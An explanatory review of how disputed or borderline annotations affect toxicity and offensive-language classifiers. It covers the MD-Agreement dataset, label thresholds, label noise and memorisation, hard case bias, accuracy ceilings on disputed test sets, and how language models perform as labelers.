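Developers sometimes label texts using an existing classifier's scores instead of annotators. They then have to choose a threshold, and changing it changes the labels of many texts. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI Security Literacy*, a proposal for teaching the subject in schools. They used 19,906 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web with scores from Perspective API. The share of prompts counted as toxic fell from 35.6% at a threshold of 0.3 to 21.8% at 0.5 and 12.4% at 0.7.

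Almost a quarter of the prompts therefore change label between the loosest and the strictest threshold, although their text and scores stay the same. About a tenth (10.5%) scored between 0.4 and 0.6, which makes them borderline for the model that scored them. The scores don't measure agreement among annotators, so people might find many of these prompts easy to label.

### The MD-Agreement dataset

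Much of the evidence on borderline training examples comes from MD-Agreement, a dataset Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues built for *Agreeing to Disagree*. The dataset contains 10,753 English tweets from 2020 about COVID-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Five annotators from the United States, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, labelled each tweet as offensive or not offensive.

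Leonardelli and colleagues tried to exclude careless votes. Each batch of five tweets included a test tweet that three expert linguists had all labelled the same way. If an annotator got the test tweet wrong, the researchers threw out the batch. Afterwards they removed all votes from anyone who scored below 70% on the test tweets, and dropped any tweet left with fewer than five votes. Because the test tweets were clear cases, these checks should remove inattentive votes while keeping most votes that reflect differences of opinion. They can't detect an annotator who labels the easy tweets carefully but rushes the hard ones.

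| Votes for "offensive" | Tweets | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 866 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 1,113 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 1,389 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 1,673 | 15.6% |
| 1 | 2,043 | 19.0% |
| 0 | 3,669 | 34.1% |

Under majority vote, 31% of the tweets are labelled offensive. Requiring only two votes would raise that share to 47%, and requiring four would lower it to 18%. So a cut-off on human votes affects the labels at least as much as a threshold on machine scores.

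*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) reproduces some of the tweets with the closest votes. A tweet calling Joe Biden "Dementia-Joe" was labelled not offensive by three votes to two, and one accusing Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, of trying to kill people was labelled offensive by the same margin. Both tweets attack a named politician, and changing one vote would have reversed either label.

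Close votes are much more common in MD-Agreement than in ordinary Twitter data because Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately looked for tweets likely to produce them. They started with 400,000 tweets and trained five classifiers on an older dataset of abusive tweets to help decide which ones to send to annotators. All five were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They varied the training data slightly so that the classifiers would sometimes disagree, for example by repeating the offensive examples in one version and the harmless ones in another.

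The five classifiers all agreed on about 92% of the 400,000 tweets, split 4 to 1 on about 5%, and split 3 to 2 on the remaining 3%. The researchers then picked equal numbers of tweets from these three groups, with half of those from each group predicted to be offensive. This raised the share of 3-to-2 splits from about 3% to a third.

Among the selected tweets, 28% had weak agreement among human annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated a figure of 12.4% for the whole pool by assuming that tweets with the same classifier votes would divide people equally often inside and outside the selection. The estimate is much lower because most of the pool must be tweets that all five classifiers labelled harmless. In the selection, only 8% of these had weak agreement, compared with roughly a third of the rest.

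The same estimate puts the proportion of offensive tweets in the pool at 11%, compared with 31% in the dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues had already collected five votes on each of 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval, a competition for offensive language classifiers, because they suspected that a shortage of disputed tweets had helped competitors reach high scores. Only 9.6% of those tweets had weak agreement, and they made the estimate to see whether this finding held more widely. Given both results, a training set drawn at random from Twitter might contain about one weak-agreement tweet in ten, less than half the proportion in MD-Agreement.

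### Ways of finding borderline examples

The most direct method is to count votes. Villate-Castillo and colleagues turn them into a disagreement score:

d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

Here a is the proportion of annotators who voted "toxic". A 5 to 0 vote gives d = 0, 4 to 1 gives 0.4, 3 to 2 gives 0.8, and an even split gives 1. Entropy, a common measure of unpredictability, would give 0.72 for a 4 to 1 vote and 0.97 for a 3 to 2 vote. They rejected entropy partly because it gives very similar values to texts with high disagreement.

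No formula can correct for having only five votes, though. A text with a toxic share of 0.5 still gets a unanimous vote 6% of the time, and one with a toxic share of 0.9 gets a 3 to 2 vote 8% of the time. A set of weak-agreement texts will therefore include some whose labels few people would dispute.

Votes are expensive, so researchers also use disagreement among models. In MD-Agreement, agreement among the five classifiers correlated with agreement among the five annotators at 0.51. Five classifiers of an older type gave almost the same result (0.50).

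In the published counts, this method was good at picking out plainly harmless tweets but not much use for finding disputed ones among the rest. People had weak agreement on 34% of the tweets on which the classifiers split 3 to 2, and were unanimous on 35%. Weak agreement was about as common, at 33%, among tweets that all five classifiers called offensive. Leonardelli and colleagues also tried training BERT to recognise ambiguous tweets directly, but it performed poorly in preliminary experiments.

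A different approach looks for predictions that change during training. Swayamdipta and colleagues record the probability that a model gives to an example's label after each pass through the training data. They call the mean of these probabilities the confidence and their standard deviation the variability.

Suppose a model makes five passes through the training data and gives one comment's assigned label probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. The mean, called confidence, is 0.6, and the standard deviation, called variability, is 0.23. For another comment, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, so confidence is 0.1 and variability is 0.03. "Dataset Cartography" calls the first comment "ambiguous" because its probability fluctuates, and the second "hard-to-learn" because its probability stays low.

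In a dataset where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that human agreement was closely related to the model's confidence. Variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known, so the "ambiguous" examples, which have high variability, weren't quite the ones people disagreed about most. A researcher who wants texts that people dispute should perhaps look for low confidence instead of high variability.

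Low confidence can also indicate a label error. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels in a reasoning dataset called WinoGrande, choosing examples that had been easy for the model to learn, and retrained the model. Its confidence in the reversed labels fell so far that a simple detector using only confidence separated altered from unaltered examples perfectly in a test, compared with an F1 of 70% when the detector used only variability.

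They then ran the confidence-based detector on the original datasets, and two of them relabelled 50 examples that it had flagged and 50 that it hadn't. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In the sentence dataset, the figures were 76% and 4%. The detector is useful for finding examples that need a second look, but it flags both mistakes and real ambiguity, so someone still has to read the flagged examples.

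Variability looks more useful for finding disagreement in a task closer to toxicity. In *SQUARE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) built a Korean dataset of answers to sensitive questions, such as whether the government should spend more to stimulate the economy. Three annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. Lee and colleagues report that annotators tended to disagree about the answers with high variability. This doesn't contradict the result on sentence pairs, because variability can be related to disagreement on its own and still add little once confidence is known.

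Lee and colleagues wanted answers that were hard for the classifier but clear to people, so they took the answers on which all three annotators agreed, kept the quarter with the highest variability, and gave these to a language model as examples to imitate. Requiring unanimity lowered the average variability, as one would expect if some of the texts that divide people are also hard for the classifier. Researchers who select by variability alone will get an unknown mixture of texts that people dispute and texts that are hard only for the classifier.

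### Ways of adding them to a training set

Once researchers have found borderline examples, they can swap them for clear examples or add them to the clear ones. An invented experiment illustrates the difference using five training sets with the same proportion of toxic texts.

| Training set | Clear examples | Borderline examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Replacement | 600 | 300 | 900 |
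| Addition | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Larger clear set | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Smaller clear set | 600 | 0 | 600 |

If the replacement set produces a worse classifier than the baseline, borderline examples are less useful than clear ones, which matters when deciding which texts to pay annotators to label. This result doesn't show that the borderline examples did any harm, because the replacement set also has 300 fewer clear examples. To test for harm, the researchers need to compare it with the smaller clear set. If the replacement set produces the better classifier, the borderline examples helped, though less than clear ones would have.

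Comparing the addition set with the baseline is more practical, since a developer who already has borderline examples must decide whether to include them. But if F1 rises, it may be only because the classifier saw more text. The larger clear set shows how much 300 ordinary examples would have improved F1.

Leonardelli and colleagues used both replacement and addition. They made three training sets of 900 tweets each, one for each agreement level, with 300 tweets per topic and equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets. Comparing these sets is an extreme form of replacement, because every example changes. The weak-agreement set gave the lowest F1. They also combined the sets into sets of 1,800 and 2,700 tweets, which makes it possible to study addition.

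The experiment had no set of 1,800 unanimous tweets, so it can't show how adding 900 weak-agreement tweets compares with adding 900 more clear ones. The closest comparison adds 900 tweets with mild agreement. Weak-agreement tweets also make up a third, half or all of every set that contains them. A typical sample of tweets would have about 12%, and going from none to 12% could have quite a different effect from going from none to half.

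Swayamdipta and colleagues mostly used replacement. They trained models on a third of the data, chosen for high variability, low confidence or some other property, and compared them with a model trained on a random third. They also took the 17% of WinoGrande with the highest variability and replaced increasing shares of it with easy examples, keeping the total fixed. Training failed on the high-variability examples alone but succeeded once a tenth of them were replaced with easy ones. Varying the proportions in this way can reveal effects that a comparison of all-clear and all-borderline sets would miss.

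Keeping the class balance constant matters because borderline examples are more often labelled toxic. Rair and colleagues report that in MD-Agreement's training portion, 17.1% of the unanimous tweets are offensive, compared with 32.9% of those with mild agreement and 45.2% of those with weak agreement. Adding all 1,884 weak-agreement tweets to the 2,778 unanimous ones would raise the proportion of offensive tweets from 17% to 28%. A classifier trained on the combined set would probably flag more tweets for that reason alone, which could raise recall and lower precision even if the added tweets were unambiguous.

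Balancing the classes removes this problem, but the sets have to be small because unanimously offensive tweets are scarce, and chance has a larger effect on results from small sets. A balanced dataset is also half offensive, compared with about 11% of the original pool, so precision measured on balanced test data will usually overstate a classifier's precision on ordinary tweets.

Researchers can test whether the labels on borderline examples contain any information by replacing them with random ones. When Leonardelli and colleagues did this for tweets with weak annotator agreement, F1 fell, which would not be expected if the annotators had been guessing.

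The result shows only that the labels are better than random guesses. When five people vote 3 to 2 on a text that 60% of the population would label one way, their majority matches that view 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The advantage is small for a single tweet, but a classifier can learn from it over several hundred. The control can't show that the labels are free of mistakes or that including the tweets is better than leaving them out. Testing whether to include them requires a comparison with a training set without them.

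In random label flipping, researchers reverse the labels of randomly chosen training examples, which takes little effort and works even on datasets that publish no votes. But most randomly chosen texts are clear, so this method mainly creates obvious mistakes, such as labelling "Thanks, that helped a lot" as toxic. Split votes, by contrast, put most of their doubtful labels on texts like the junction comment, where there is a case for either label. A classifier may well react differently to the two methods, even if they produce the same number of doubtful labels.

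## How borderline examples change what a classifier learns

What a classifier learns from borderline examples depends on how many similar comments the training set contains and whether the model can tell them apart.

### The score that minimises the loss

Suppose a huge training set contains many comments so alike that the model gives them all the same score p, and 60% of them carry the label "toxic". Their average loss is

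average loss = −[0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose 60% of the labels for a text are "toxic" and a classifier gives it a toxicity score of p. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.693 at p = 0.5, 0.673 at p = 0.6 and 0.984 at p = 0.9. In general, if a share q of the labels are "toxic", the slope of the average loss is (1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p, which is zero only when p = q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score that minimizes the average loss is therefore the probability that the text's label is "toxic".

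That probability depends on the text's toxic share and on how the dataset's creators produce labels. The table gives the best score for three toxic shares, and the toxic share at which the score reaches 0.5.

| How the labels arise | Share 0.4 | Share 0.6 | Share 0.9 | Score reaches 0.5 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator per text | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Majority of five | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
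| One annotator, then 20% of all labels flip | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| One annotator, then 20% of "toxic" labels become "not toxic" | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| "Toxic" if at least two of five say so | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Label errors that are equally likely in both directions don't move the classifier's decision boundary. If q is the share of people who call a comment toxic, flipping a share e of all labels changes q to q + e × (1 − 2q), which leaves q = 0.5 unchanged. The boundary does move when errors are more likely in one direction. For example, if a fifth of the "toxic" labels are wrongly recorded as "non-toxic", the classifier will pass comments that up to 62% of people call toxic, and recall will fall.

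Majority vote also leaves the boundary at 0.5, but it pushes scores further from 0.5 than the toxic share. A toxic share of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.648 with three votes per text and 0.683 with five. This changes which comments are flagged at other thresholds. With five votes, a comment with a toxic share of 0.65 would score 0.76 and exceed a threshold of 0.7. Random flipping pulls scores toward 0.5, so with 20% of labels flipped, a comment needs a toxic share of 0.83 to score 0.7.

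### The weight of borderline examples in training

Real training sets are finite, and training lowers the loss in small steps. The model first computes a raw number z, which can be anything, and then squeezes it into a score p between 0 and 1. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to z, and it determines how strongly an example changes the model. For a text labelled toxic, the loss is −ln(p), whose slope with respect to p is −1/p. The usual squeezing function has a slope of p × (1 − p). Multiplying the two gives p − 1. The same steps for a text labelled not toxic give p, so in both cases

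gradient = p − y

Suppose a partly trained model gives each of 900 clear comments a probability of 0.98 for its labelled class, and scores 100 borderline comments near 0.5. The gradients add up to 18 for the clear comments, at 0.02 each, and to about 50 for the borderline ones, at about 0.5 each. The borderline comments are a tenth of the training set but supply about 74% of the total gradient magnitude. At the start of training, when every comment scores around 0.5, they supply only about 10%.

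The 74% overstates the influence of the borderline comments, because gradients from opposite labels partly cancel. If 60 of the 100 borderline comments are labelled toxic and the model treats them all alike, their gradients at p = 0.5 sum to −60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.5 = −10. At p = 0.6 the gradients sum to zero, so these comments stop changing the model.

Conflicting labels cancel out poorly in small samples. If ten similar comments each have an even chance of either label, seven or more will get the same label 34% of the time, and the model may learn that chance imbalance as a rule. Repeated training passes don't help, because the labels stay the same. New votes for each pass would average out, but nobody collects labels that way.

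Conflicting labels also fail to cancel out when the model can distinguish the comments. A large model can learn a high score for a complaint about one road junction and a low score for a nearly identical complaint about another. It then fits both labels almost perfectly by memorising them.

After that, the gradients shrink, which makes the labels responsible hard to find. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers until the models had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. On photographs for which human annotators had got 40% of the labels wrong, a randomly chosen wrong label then had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one only about three times in four. But the wrong labels were still lowering accuracy. When the researchers removed the examples their own detector flagged and retrained the models, accuracy rose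 by 11.6 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by no more than two. Removing disputed texts would probably improve accuracy less, since many of their labels are not wrong.

### When models memorise labels

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, replaced 40% of the labels in a set of news articles with random wrong ones. BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test articles rose, then fell sharply as the model memorised the wrong labels. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) had already described this pattern in BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. It also found that memorisation began only after a long stretch of training, a delay it attributes mostly to the models' pre-training. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy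 on held-out examples peaks.

Later experiments with larger language models confirm that random wrong labels can do serious harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in a set of reviews that models had to classify as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy in percent on correctly labelled reviews.

| Labels flipped | GPT-2 (0.12 billion parameters) | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
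|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |

With unlimited data, random flips below 50% should not move the boundary, so these losses must come from finite data and the way the models fit it. The losses don't consistently follow model size. Llama-2 lost the least with 40% of labels flipped, but Qwen2 lost more than the smaller GPT-2. Llama-2 also did better with 30% of labels flipped than with none, so chance differences between runs may account for a few points. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards.

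Researchers have since found that models do not always learn general patterns before they memorise. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, did see this order in a small language model trained on four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. At first, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the wrongly labelled examples. It later memorised the wrong sums but still solved new additions almost perfectly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, instead found that small networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones early in training. They suggest this happens because each wrong label produces a larger gradient. However, they computed every update from the whole dataset at once, whereas developers usually train text classifiers in small batches.

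Early stopping isn't always useful. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labelled images and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Smaller and shallower networks became less accurate on cats and dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper ones reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label. Results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. Memorising a doubtful toxicity label may therefore do little harm in some models, but these image experiments can't show which ones.

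### Why random flips are a poor stand-in for split votes

Most of these experiments used random wrong labels, which correct labels on similar examples can outweigh. If a researcher flips 5% of the labels in a group of similar, clearly toxic comments, the best score for the group drops only to about 0.95. When about half the labels in a group are toxic, neither label has a clear majority, so a few labels can determine which side of the boundary the group falls on.

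Zhu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on news articles dropped by only about 10% when 70% of the labels were wrong. The correct label was still the most common, because the dataset had four classes and the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other three. Each article had a 30% chance of keeping its correct label and a 23% chance of getting any particular wrong one.

Zhu and colleagues also tested labels from keyword rules, such as one that assigns the topic "Africa" to articles containing the name of an African country. These rules repeat the same mistake wherever the same words occur. On news in Hausa, with about half the labels wrong, accuracy fell by up to 35%. Part of the difference from the results with random errors may come from the amount of data, since there were 2,045 Hausa training texts and 108,000 in the English set. But the losses also suggest that the type of error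 matters. At early stopping, a wrong label had a higher loss than a right one 96% of the time with random errors, and 65% of the time in Hausa.

Human mistakes also follow patterns. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. Training on correct labels gave an F1 of 94.0 out of 100. Real expert annotations, with 5.5% errors, lowered it to 89.8. Simulated errors at a rate of 5.9% lowered it only to 93.7, although the simulation confused the same classes as often as the experts did. Across six sources of errors, real errors lowered F1 by 2.5 points more on average than simulated ones, with one exception.

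The models began to fit the real errors immediately, without first favouring the correct labels. Even ideal early stopping, which used the correct test labels to choose when to stop, raised the average F1 only from 77.2 to 77.8. Training on only the error-free sentences raised it to 86.0.

Like real labelling errors, split votes on toxicity probably depend on the text. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes simulations that imitate this by mislabelling examples more often when they lie near the decision boundary. Flipping labels at random instead imitates careless clicking, which is rare in carefully collected data. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the report of a competition on learning from disagreement, attributes under 1% of the disagreements in MD-Agreement's test set to carelessness, over 65% to subjective judgement, about 20% to ambiguous text and about 15% to missing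 information.

### The case that hard examples spoil easy ones

Researchers have two conflicting expectations about borderline examples. One is that training on them makes a classifier worse even on texts that people find easy. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, call this hard case bias. They had 20 annotators judge whether words in a text were new or related to something earlier in it. They classed a word as easy if at most two or at least 17 annotators voted "related". They classed other words as hard if at least 60% of the annotators agreed, and very hard if not.

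They then trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, and repeated this for 25 random splits of the data.

| Training examples | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and 100 hard | 0.779 | 0.645 |
| Easy and all hard | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 0.761 | 0.650 |
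| Hard | 0.620 | 0.626 |

Adding all the hard words to the training data lowered accuracy on easy words by 1.7 points and raised accuracy on hard words by 1.1 points. The classifier still had all the clear examples, so a lack of them can't explain the drop on easy words.

The change was larger than it appears from accuracy alone. Among easy words related to earlier text, precision rose from 84% to 92.1% but recall fell from 53.3% to 42.2%, lowering F1 from 0.65 to 0.58. The classifier had only two features, one based on a dictionary and one on how words are used in newspapers. In many hard cases, a rare dictionary meaning created a false connection, so the classifier learned to rely less on the dictionary and missed easy cases where the rare meaning was right. A modern language model uses far more information and might learn to tell when a rare meaning applies, so the effect could be weaker.

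Jamison and Gurevych (2015) removed training examples with low annotator agreement in five language tasks and found a statistically significant benefit in four (*Noise or additional information?*). The first and last rows of this table give correlations with the annotators' average rating, and the others give F1.

| Task | Hard test cases, before and after removal | Easy test cases, before and after removal |
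|---|---|---|
| Bias in political text | 0.144, 0.210 | 0.221, 0.222 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.330, 0.361 | 0.831, 0.831 |
| Grammatical word classes in tweets | 0.370, 0.382 | 0.878, 0.901 |
| Removing word endings | 0.568, 0.569 | 0.927, 0.924 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.115, 0.265 | 0.476, 0.505 |

Jamison and Gurevych describe the earlier result as similar, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that leaving out hard examples helped with easy test cases and hurt with hard ones, while Jamison and Gurevych found that it helped mostly with hard ones. This may be partly because Jamison and Gurevych often chose the cut-off that worked best on hard cases in a separate sample. The headline task also had only 20 hard cases.

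A stricter cut-off, which removed more examples, reduced the overall correlation for political bias from 0.236 to 0.140. Jamison and Gurevych attribute the drop to having less training data.

### The case that examples near the boundary are the most useful

Active learning gives a reason to expect the opposite. In these methods, a developer chooses which examples to pay annotators to label. Suppose a model can rank comments by harshness from 0 to 100, and all the clear ones lie below 20 or above 80. Any boundary between 20 and 80 fits them perfectly. A reliable label of "not toxic" on a comment at 45 rules out every boundary below 45, while a hundred more clear comments at 5 or 95 rule out none. The gradient formula also supports this expectation, since a comment barely changes the model if the model already gives its label a probability of 0.98.

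The argument depends on the label being reliable. For a text with a toxic share of 0.9, the majority of three votes usually matches the wider population, but for a share of 0.6 it takes about 65 votes to match it 95% of the time. A classifier can pool labels from similar texts, so 65 comparable borderline comments with one vote each might be enough, but a handful would not.

Texts that are hard only for the model, such as HateCheck's sentences that negate hate, are therefore the best candidates for this kind of benefit. The benefit is less certain with disputed texts, which may not lie near the boundary. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman plotted their hard words and found some close to the boundary and others far from it. *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels* (2016) assumes that examples on which annotators agree are probably far from the boundary, which is still a reasonable rule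 of thumb.

Borderline examples may help or harm a classifier depending on how closely the annotators were split. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021) used tissue images labelled by seven annotators. Leaving out only the images with 4 to 3 votes gave slightly better results than training on all the images. Also leaving out those with 5 to 2 votes made little difference, and training only on unanimous images gave worse results than using them all. These results suggest that images with the closest votes are mildly harmful and moderately split ones are useful, though leaving images out also reduced the amount of training data.

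### A toy problem with a mixed region

*Binary classification with ambiguous training data* (Otani, Otsubo and colleagues, 2020) uses an artificial problem to show how easily such results can mislead. The researchers scattered 400 points over a square. In the lower half, points on the left were negative and points on the right were positive, so a classifier could separate them perfectly. In the upper half, the two classes were mixed at random. The researchers marked a share r of the 200 upper points as ambiguous and excluded these when training and testing an ordinary support vector machine.

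Even a perfect classifier would get only half the remaining upper points right, so its accuracy would be

highest accuracy = [1 + 0.5 × (1 − r)] / [1 + (1 − r)]

The last column below is an estimate that assumes the real classifier also got exactly half of them right.

| r | Randomly labelled points left | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy reached | Errors in the clear half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
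| 0.1 | 180 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 4.6% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 0.794 | 0.767 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 2.9% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 0.885 | 0.853 | 4.1% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.955 | 0.931 | 2.6% |

Accuracy rises by 19 percentage points as more data points count as ambiguous, but almost all of this gain comes from the test set getting easier. Accuracy in the clear half improves unevenly, by about two percentage points. Otani and colleagues show in a plot for r = 0.5 that the mixed half causes some errors in the clear half, which is consistent with hard case bias.

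The effect can also be very small. In a second version, the researchers gave the ambiguous points random labels and trained on them too. At r = 0.9, this raised the number of randomly labelled points from 20 to 200, but accuracy on the clear half fell only from 0.931 to 0.926. The classifier made more errors at r = 0.1, with a similar number of random labels. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned each classifier on held-out points that weren't marked as ambiguous. Nearly all of these were clear at r = 0.9, while almost half had random labels at r = 0.1. Some of the harm from doubtful labels may therefore come from using them to choose a model's settings.

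The toy problem can't test whether borderline examples help, because its mixed labels contain no information. Real 3 to 2 votes contain a little information, and whether its benefit outweighs the harm may depend on which texts are in the test set.

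## What a score means when the test labels are disputed

Borderline texts also end up in test sets, where they lower a classifier's score whatever its training data. Removing them can raise accuracy mainly by making the test easier, as in the toy problem with a mixed region. To measure the effect of the training data alone, researchers have to compare classifiers on the same test texts with the same labels.

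### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose every text in a test set has a toxic share of 0.6, and three randomly chosen annotators label each one by majority vote. As calculated earlier, 64.8% of the texts will get the label "toxic". A classifier can't predict from the texts which ones will get the other label, because that depends on which annotators were chosen. The best strategy is to classify them all as toxic, so no classifier can have an expected accuracy above 64.8%.

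Real test sets mix such texts with clearer ones. If they make up a share s of the test set and all the other labels are certain, then

highest expected accuracy = (1 − s) + s × 0.648

More votes per text raise this ceiling, but slowly.

| Texts with a toxic share of 0.6 | 3 votes per text | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the test set | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| 30% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
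| 100% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 78.7% |

The ceiling comes from the test labels, not from any weakness in the classifier. A classifier that called all the 0.6 texts toxic would agree with most people every time, yet about a third of the labels would count against it. A classifier can beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set, or by learning the habits of particular annotators if the same few people labelled the training and test portions.

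A classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, though researchers often assume it can't. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to argue this point. In the example above, where a text has a toxic share of 0.6, two random annotators agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a classifier that always answers "toxic" agrees with a single annotator 60% of the time.

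People can also exceed that supposed limit. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, an expert relabelled 120 German TikTok comments that crowdworkers had checked for hostility to immigrants. The expert's kappa with individual crowdworkers averaged 0.65, compared with 0.47 between crowdworkers. The expert matched the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the comments with unanimous votes but on only about 72% of the others, so people as well as machines can score low on disputed texts.

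### Relabelling the OffensEval test set

Most systems in the 2020 OffensEval competition reached an F1 above 0.90 on English tweets, whereas the classifiers in *Agreeing to Disagree* reached about 0.75 on balanced samples from MD-Agreement. To test whether a shortage of disputed tweets in OffensEval explained the gap, Leonardelli and colleagues used their new votes on 1,173 of its tweets, 30% of the test set, to rescore the 81 of 85 submitted systems with an overall F1 above 0.75.

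| Agreement in the new votes | Tweets | Offensive | Average F1 of the 81 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 887 (75.6%) | 15% | 0.915 |
| Mild | 173 (14.7%) | 61% | 0.817 |
| Weak | 113 (9.6%) | 52% | 0.656 |

The new majority differed from the official label on 75 tweets, and half of these had weak agreement. About a third of the weak-agreement tweets changed label, compared with 3.5% of the rest. A system that reproduced the official labels perfectly would be only about 67% accurate on the weak-agreement tweets when scored against the new labels.

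Disagreement may not explain the whole decline, because the proportion of offensive tweets also differs between the three groups, and this affects F1. But disagreement probably explains most of the decline, because in a separate experiment with balanced classes, a single classifier's F1 still fell from 0.860 on unanimous tweets to 0.574 on weak-agreement ones.

The overall score depends on the mix of tweets in the test set. Weighting the three averages by OffensEval's proportions gives about 0.88, and weighting them by MD-Agreement's gives about 0.81. This calculation is rough because F1 scores don't combine exactly this way, but it suggests that the same systems would have scored clearly lower on a test set with more disputed tweets.

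### Language models without extra training

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on all 10,753 tweets in MD-Agreement. The zero-shot prompt defined offensive language but included no labelled examples. The table gives accuracy and then F1, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | Unanimous | Mild | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0, 85.2 | 80.7, 74.6 | 59.9, 57.1 |
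| Claude 3.5 | 92.6, 83.1 | 76.4, 72.0 | 60.0, 62.6 |
| o1-preview | 92.0, 81.3 | 77.5, 72.0 | 59.1, 58.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.4, 81.4 | 74.5, 72.0 | 58.0, 64.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0, 64.0 | 62.4, 63.3 | 54.3, 63.2 |

F1 is misleading on the weak-agreement tweets. GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 than GPT-4o there, despite being less accurate, because it flagged more tweets. Since 45% of these tweets are offensive, a program that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of 62.4, also higher than GPT-4o's.

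Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to nuances that the models fail to capture. The ceiling offers a simpler explanation for much of it. When a text has a toxic share of 0.6, a 3 to 2 majority matches the wider population's view only 60% of the time, so nobody can expect an accuracy above 60% on such texts. The best models scored almost exactly 60%. Some of the tweets must have been less evenly disputed, though, because a model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset scored about 65% on the weak-agreement test tweets.

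Plain labelling mistakes can't explain the low scores. Sandri and colleagues reviewed 2,570 of the dataset's disputed tweets and found errors in only 12.

The models' errors also leaned towards calling tweets offensive. On weak-agreement tweets that the majority had called not offensive, Lu and colleagues report an accuracy of 45.8%. Models differed widely. Their accuracy and F1 scores imply that GPT-4o got about 61% of these tweets right and GPT-3.5 only 27%. The prompt may partly explain the errors, because it counted all profanity as offensive. MD-Agreement's annotators probably had no such rule, since Leonardelli and colleagues added profanity to their guidelines only when they relabelled OffensEval.

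Lu and colleagues also asked most of the models about each tweet five times, varying the randomness of the output. Even on weak-agreement tweets, each model mostly repeated its own answers, with a kappa above 0.75. Lu and colleagues call this overconfidence, but a classifier that always gave the most popular answer would also repeat itself, and it would have the best possible accuracy. The repetition is a problem only if someone reads the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of the toxic share. Different models agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.28 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on these tweets, so the label a disputed tweet receives depends heavily on the choice of model.

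### Newer models

All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest tests of newer models use other kinds of text. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify political texts. In the seven studies with the more reliable human labels, the models matched one human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they didn't. These are averages over all 13 models, some old and small, but the drop resembles the one on tweets.

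Over-flagging still occurs. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to relabel texts that people had already checked for hate speech. The model labeled 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as non-hateful, for a precision of 0.817 and a recall of 0.918. These figures don't separate disputed texts from clear ones, so people might also disagree about some of the 748.

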